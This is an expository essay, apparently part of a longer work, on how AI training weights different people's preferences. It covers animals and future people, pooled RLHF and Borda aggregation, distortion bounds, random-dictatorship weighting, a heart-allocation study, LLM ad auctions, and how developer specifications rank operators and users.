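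Another approach separates what people want from what affects their interests. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) formalizes a suggestion it draws from John Stuart Mill, that a change can be legitimate even if some people would rather it didn't happen. On that view, Prude's dislike of Lewd's reading need not count as a harm. But it is hard to decide what does count, since a person who finds blasphemy unbearable may suffer as much as one who can't sleep because of noise.

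*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Sen's theorem to people who train language models by rating possible answers to a political question. The comparison is loose, because an answer a model gives to millions of users isn't any one rater's private business. The theorem fits better when each user has their own assistant and others object to what it says in private.

### Those who can't pay

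Children, future people and animals have no money to bid with, so in a market their interests count only when someone else spends money on their behalf. Most parents do this for their children, but a child whose parents are poor or unkind gets little.

Future people are somewhat better represented than they seem to be, because investors can buy things now to sell to them later. If people a century from now would pay a million dollars for a forest, an investor could pay about 12,300 dollars for it today, at an interest rate of 4.5 percent a year. Anyone willing to pay more to cut it down would outbid the investor. Future people also can't be charged for something they will all get anyway, such as a stable climate, so investors have no reason to make even that small bid for these goods.

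Animals depend entirely on human concern. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. Moorhouse and MacAskill think much past moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested and organized, which chickens can't do. People who will never exist can't complain about not existing either, and designers could make digital minds that never object to serving.

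Hanson wants a search for good deals to include animals and future people, even those who may never exist. The economist Adam Ozimek objected that counting people who don't exist would make creating as many people as possible society's first priority. Equal weights would have this problem too. If every possible person's wish to exist had a weight of 1, an AI might sacrifice nearly everything the living want to create more people. It could avoid this by counting only people who will exist whatever it does, but many of its decisions would change who is born.

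Giving all living humans equal weight doesn't necessarily help animals, which have no money. Suppose better conditions for hens would raise the rich person's utility by 0.005, because the rich person cares about animals, and lower that of each of the nine poor people by 0.002, because eggs would be more expensive. The rich person would pay 4,988 dollars for the change, and the others would accept about 180 dollars in total as compensation, so the change goes ahead under wealth weighting. If the ten people are weighted equally, the gain is 0.005 and the loss is 0.018, so the hens stay in their cages. If the poor people cared about hens and the rich person wanted cheap eggs, the results could be reversed.

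Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition leaves animals in a similar position, because they get only what living humans want for them. Equal standing serves those without money better when it counts them directly, which is easier with equal weights than with votes or budgets. An AI can estimate how much a hen suffers and add that to the sum, but someone would have to use a vote or a budget on the hen's behalf. If parents used their children's votes, large families would gain influence.

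The designers would still have to decide how much a hen counts. Range normalization would give each hen the same weight as a person, so a thousand hens would outweigh the ten people on almost any question that affected the hens. If moving a hen from its worst life to its best instead counts a thousandth as much as moving a person from their worst life to their best, the thousand hens together count as one more person. That is enough to get them out of their cages if leaving improves each hen's life by more than 1.3 percent of the distance between its worst life and its best.

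## The weights that AI training applies now

The developers of language models don't write down a weight for each hen or each person. Their training methods apply weights anyway, because each rater's judgments move the finished model by some amount. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
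2. The developer fits a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. If answers x and y have scores r(x) and r(y), the program predicts that a rater will choose x with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))). This formula is called the Bradley-Terry model.
3. The developer trains the language model to give answers with high scores while staying close to its earlier behavior.

In pooled RLHF, the second step ignores who made each choice. Suppose the ten people each compare answers A and B once, and only the rich person chooses A. B wins nine of the ten comparisons, so its score is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. The difference would be the same if A saved the rich person's life. But if the rich person makes the comparison 90 times and the others make it five times each, A wins 90 of the 135 comparisons and gets the higher score.

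A person's influence therefore depends on how many comparisons they make. Developers pay raters, so people who need the work may have more say than richer people who don't.

### Counting wins

With more than two answers, the scores also depend on which answers the raters compare. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and raters who compare every pair equally often.

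Suppose three of five raters rank a short answer first, a long answer second, and a long answer with a table third. The other two rank the long answer first, the one with a table second, and the short answer third.

| | Preferred to the short answer by | Preferred to the long answer by | Preferred to the one with a table by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long answer | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
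| Long answer with a table | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The long answer scores highest, although most raters prefer the short one. If the raters had never seen the answer with a table, the short answer would have scored highest. An answer that is nobody's favorite can therefore change the result, as option D did under range normalization.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the three who like the short answer say they prefer the table to the plain long answer, the long answer's average falls to 40 percent and the short one wins.

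Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm to minorities with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. If 80 percent of customers each gain 0.01 units of utility from this and 20 percent each lose 1, the average falls by about 0.19.

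Their remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of just one. A wide range can show that raters disagree about the Pell Grant. The company would still have to decide whose preference matters more.

### How much welfare pooling can lose

Raters do reveal something about how strongly they feel, because they choose more consistently when more is at stake for them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much this information helps. It assumes that everyone's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities multiplied by a number β. With a β of 10, someone who gains 0.1 from the better answer chooses it 73 percent of the time, and someone who gains 1 chooses it almost always. The second person has ten times as much at stake, but their chance of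 choosing the better answer is only about twice as far above 50 percent.

This can hide a large difference in welfare. Suppose 31.6 percent of raters get a utility of 1 from one answer and nothing from any other. The rest get nothing from that answer and 0.1 from each of the others. With a β of 10, raters as a group then choose each answer in every pair half the time. If each rater makes only one comparison, no training method can identify the answer the minority prefers. Yet that answer gives an average utility of 0.32, while each of the others gives 0.07.

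Gölz and colleagues call the ratio between the best possible average utility and what a method achieves its distortion. They prove that when each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

This is about 2.5 when β is 5 and about 5 when β is 10. If there is no limit on how far the model can move from its earlier behavior, pooled RLHF's distortion is at most the square of that number, or about 25 when β is 10.

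The requirement to stay close to earlier behavior can make RLHF far worse. Suppose nearly every comparison is between a popular answer *c* and either answer *a* or answer *b*, but the requirement means the finished model can hardly ever give *c*. Most people get a utility of 1 from *c*, 0.1 from *a* and 0 from *b*. One person in 5,000 gets 1 from *b* and nothing from the others. With a β of 10, *b* beats *c* slightly more often than *a* does, because that one person nearly always chooses *b*. RLHF therefore scores *b* above *a*, and the model gives *b*. The average utility is then a five-hundredth of what *a* would produce.

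That case is contrived. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when raters compare answers the model itself would have given, which is how developers often collect comparisons. They also show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, always achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a model whose answers raters would choose at least half the time, on average, over those of any other model the developer allows, and it does this without giving answers scores.

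Nash learning still gives more influence to people who make more comparisons. The bounds also assume that everyone's utility is already on a common scale.

### Writing the weights down

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si, Doshi-Velez and Procaccia make the weights an explicit input. They describe each option by a list of features, such as how long a kidney patient has waited, and estimate how much each feature matters to each person. A designer chooses each person's welfare weight, and the best model picks the option with the larger weighted sum of utilities.

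They measure each person's welfare relative to a model that chooses by coin toss. If one option is worth 2 units more to Ann than the other, and the model chooses it 80 percent of the time, her welfare from that decision is 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6. If the model chooses it 20 percent of the time, her welfare is −0.6. Her overall score is the average over all the model's decisions.

An alternative to maximizing a sum is a weighted random dictatorship. The designer fixes each person's chance of selection in advance, then draws one person at random for each decision and does what that person would choose. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's answer matters only when the draw picks them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can give each person the same expected welfare as this lottery would, or come as close as the designer likes, without a draw.

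They also show that pooled RLHF is nearly the same as answering each question by picking a random rater and copying that rater's choice. Everyone's welfare is the same under both methods if the training questions resemble the questions the model later faces. A rater who supplies 5 percent of the comparisons on every question would be picked 5 percent of the time.

| How the designer sets the chances | Probability of A |
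|---|---|
| Equally among the ten people | 0.10 |
| By comparisons, when the rich person makes 90 of 135 | 0.67 |
| By wealth | 0.92 |

This differs from the Borda result, in which the answer with the highest count wins outright, because the two results assume different amounts of optimization. Wojtowicz and colleagues' model gives each answer about as often as the raters chose it, while a developer who trains the model to maximize its score gets the top answer nearly every time. With equal chances, Wojtowicz and colleagues' model picks A a tenth of the time, and the score-maximizing model never does.

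The lottery protects against lies only when raters always choose the option they prefer. If raters sometimes choose the other option by mistake, as in the Bradley-Terry model, a rater can gain influence by pretending to be more certain than they are.

### What happened with real preferences

A random dictatorship can lose nearly all the available welfare when one person cares a great deal and everyone else mildly prefers the opposite. To see how much it loses in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues used choices people had made about four subjects. The choices about food came from 19 people with a stake in a food rescue program, and those about AI models' answers from 2,387 people in a dataset that covers five countries. Another subject was trolley problems, in which people chose whom a vehicle should spare.

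| | Welfare lost by an equal random dictatorship | Average majority margin | New choices the estimated preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 88% |
| Language model answers | 26.0% | 0.60 | 75% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 | 80% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60% |

The loss is measured against a model that maximizes the equally weighted sum. A majority margin of 0.66 means people split 83 to 17 on a typical question, and 0.41 means about 70 to 30. The loss from the lottery is larger where people disagree more. With kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which features were good but differed over how much each one mattered.

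The figure for trolley problems is the least reliable, because the estimated preferences predicted people's other choices only a little better than a coin toss. All four figures also depend on the scale of each person's utility, which Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate from how consistently the person chooses. A decisive person therefore counts for more in the sum than a hesitant one who may care just as much.

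With language model answers, some people did worse than they would have with a coin toss, whether the model maximized the sum or used pooled RLHF or random dictatorship. A designer can prevent this by setting a floor under everyone's welfare and maximizing the sum within that limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a floor works by raising the weights of the people who would otherwise fall below it.

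The example of the ten people shows how much extra weight a floor can require. If nobody may do worse than with a coin toss, the AI has to choose A exactly half the time, since any other probability puts someone below the floor. An AI that maximizes a weighted sum would accept this only if the designer raised the rich person's weight from 1 to 45. Floors reduce average welfare less when an AI makes many decisions, because someone who loses from one can gain from another. Even so, tighter floors lowered average welfare in the data on model answers. A few people accounted for most of that reduction, and everyone else would have gained if the designer had left them out.

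Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the weights and floors has a great deal of power. They reply that the developer already has that power in ordinary RLHF, because it decides who becomes a rater.

### Equal lengths for heart transplants

Scaling everyone's preferences to the same size keeps decisive people from counting more. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, by Zilberstein and colleagues, did this with 26 people from academic communities. The participants compared possible results of a national system for allocating donor hearts. One result might add more years of life per heart, while another might give more transplants to patients from poor areas. Each participant made about 40 comparisons, which gave the researchers six numbers per person, one for the importance of each goal.

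The researchers scaled each person's six numbers so that their squares added up to 1, then averaged the lists. As with range and variance normalization, the choice of scale affects how much extra weight people with a single concern get. Someone who cares only about years of life counts about 2.4 times as much on that goal as someone who cares equally about all six. If the researchers had made the numbers themselves add up to 1, the ratio would have been six.

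| Goal | Average importance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for patients who are hard to match for biological reasons | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for patients from poor areas | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Shorter distances for donor hearts | 0.04 | 0.04 |

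The averages don't show how much participants disagreed. For patients who are hard to match, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so a few participants must have cared about these patients far more than the rest did.

The researchers then trained an allocation policy to maximize the averaged utility and tested it in a simulation of April to December 2019. It achieved 95 percent of what a planner who knew the future could have, compared with 66 percent for the current US policy. Years of life gained per heart rose from 4.5 to 10.1, and the transplant rate for patients from poor areas rose from 58.8 to 66.2 percent. Hearts traveled an average of 731 miles instead of 610.

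The new policy did better on most of the goals, so someone who disliked the averaged weights might still prefer it. But the study gave equal weight to 26 people at universities, and patients waiting for a heart had no say unless they were among those 26. Weighting raters equally gives the people affected by the decisions equal standing only if the raters represent them.

### Bidding for words

Some researchers have designed systems in which money sets the weights directly. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023), Duetting, Mirrokni and colleagues consider advertisers who want to influence a text that an AI writes for all of them. Each advertiser submits a bid and has its own language model, which gives a probability for every possible next word. One way to combine the models is to average their probabilities, weighted by the bids.

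Suppose an airline bids 3 dollars and a hotel bids 1 dollar for an advertisement about Hawaii. The airline's model gives the next word "flights" a probability of 0.8, and the hotel's model gives it 0.2. The combined probability, weighted by bid, is (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/4 = 0.65. If the hotel raises its bid to 3 dollars, the probability falls to 0.5. This is a weighted random dictatorship over single words, in which each advertiser's chance of choosing the next word is proportional to its bid. The system repeats the calculation for every word, and its payment rule resembles a second-price auction.

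Weighting by payment seems fair enough for an advertisement that two companies are paying for. It is harder to justify when the text answers somebody else's question. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) addresses this case. Its system writes several possible answers and favors those that advertisers value, while also taking into account how well each answer suits the user. Much as in the pivotal mechanism, payments are set so that advertisers do best by reporting honestly.

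Users don't bid in such a system, so the platform has to decide how much worse an answer it will give them in return for advertisers' money. If a student asks how to pay for college, a lender might bid for an answer about loans, but no one earns a commission for recommending a Pell Grant. A platform that gives little weight to the student's interest would mention the loan first, even if every advertiser reported its preferences honestly.

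### Following the customers

AI may come to favor people with money even without an auction. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers need revenue to pay for training.
2. They put more work into what their customers will pay for, and they learn what to improve partly from customers' feedback.
3. Training makes a model better at satisfying the people whose feedback and tasks it learns from.
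4. Therefore people who spend more have more influence over the model, although no one chose wealth weights.

The college chatbot fits this pattern. The company asked its customers what they wanted, and most of them were rich, so the chatbot favored richer students even though the company never decided that it should.

One reply is that spending on AI is much more equal than wealth. If all ten people pay 20 dollars a month for the same subscription, each supplies a tenth of the revenue, although the rich person owns 92 percent of the wealth. This gives subscribers nearly equal standing, but it gives none to people who can't afford a subscription. The near-equality also ends when businesses buy in bulk. If the rich person owns a company that spends another 1,780 dollars a month on the same AI, their share of the revenue rises to 91 percent.

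Another reply is that customers mostly want things that are good for everyone. A bank that pays for more accurate arithmetic also helps a child with homework, because both use the same model. This seems right for general abilities, but it is less convincing for choices that take effort away from something else, such as which languages a model works well in or which professions' tasks it is trained on.

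Developers can also correct the balance. Since raters' influence in pooled RLHF depends on how many comparisons they supply, the company with the college chatbot could hire more low-income raters or count each of their choices several times. It would lose some revenue if richer customers noticed a worse product, and its owners might object. Owners who care mainly about profit add few preferences of their own to those of customers, but they make it harder for a company to serve people who don't pay. So it is plausible that developers will put their effort where customers spend, but this gives no reason to think that a model will treat a poor user worse than a rich one who asks the same question.

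### What developers tell their models to do

The two best-known documents on how a model should behave rank people by role. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes operators, the businesses that build products with Claude, from users, the people who talk to it. Under it, Claude should follow an operator's reasonable instructions much as an employee would follow an employer's, and treat a user as a fairly trusted adult member of the public. Operators can limit what Claude does for users, but they can't turn it against users' basic interests.

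OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, sets out a similar "chain of command" in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of a product's developer, then the user's. The Model Spec also tells the model not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own.

Neither document makes authority depend on how much someone pays. An operator that spends $100 can restrict Claude in the same ways as one that spends $10 million. But operators usually get their role by paying for access, and a permitted operator instruction overrides a user's wish even if the user cares far more. A weighted sum of their preferences, with moderate weights, would sometimes favor the user.

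Third parties have less standing than either group. Under both documents, a model should avoid helping to cause them serious harm, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions. Suppose a landlord uses Claude to negotiate rent with a tenant. Under the constitution, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the tenant but represent only the landlord's interests. The tenant can get the same service by paying for an AI negotiator, but has to negotiate alone if they can't afford one.
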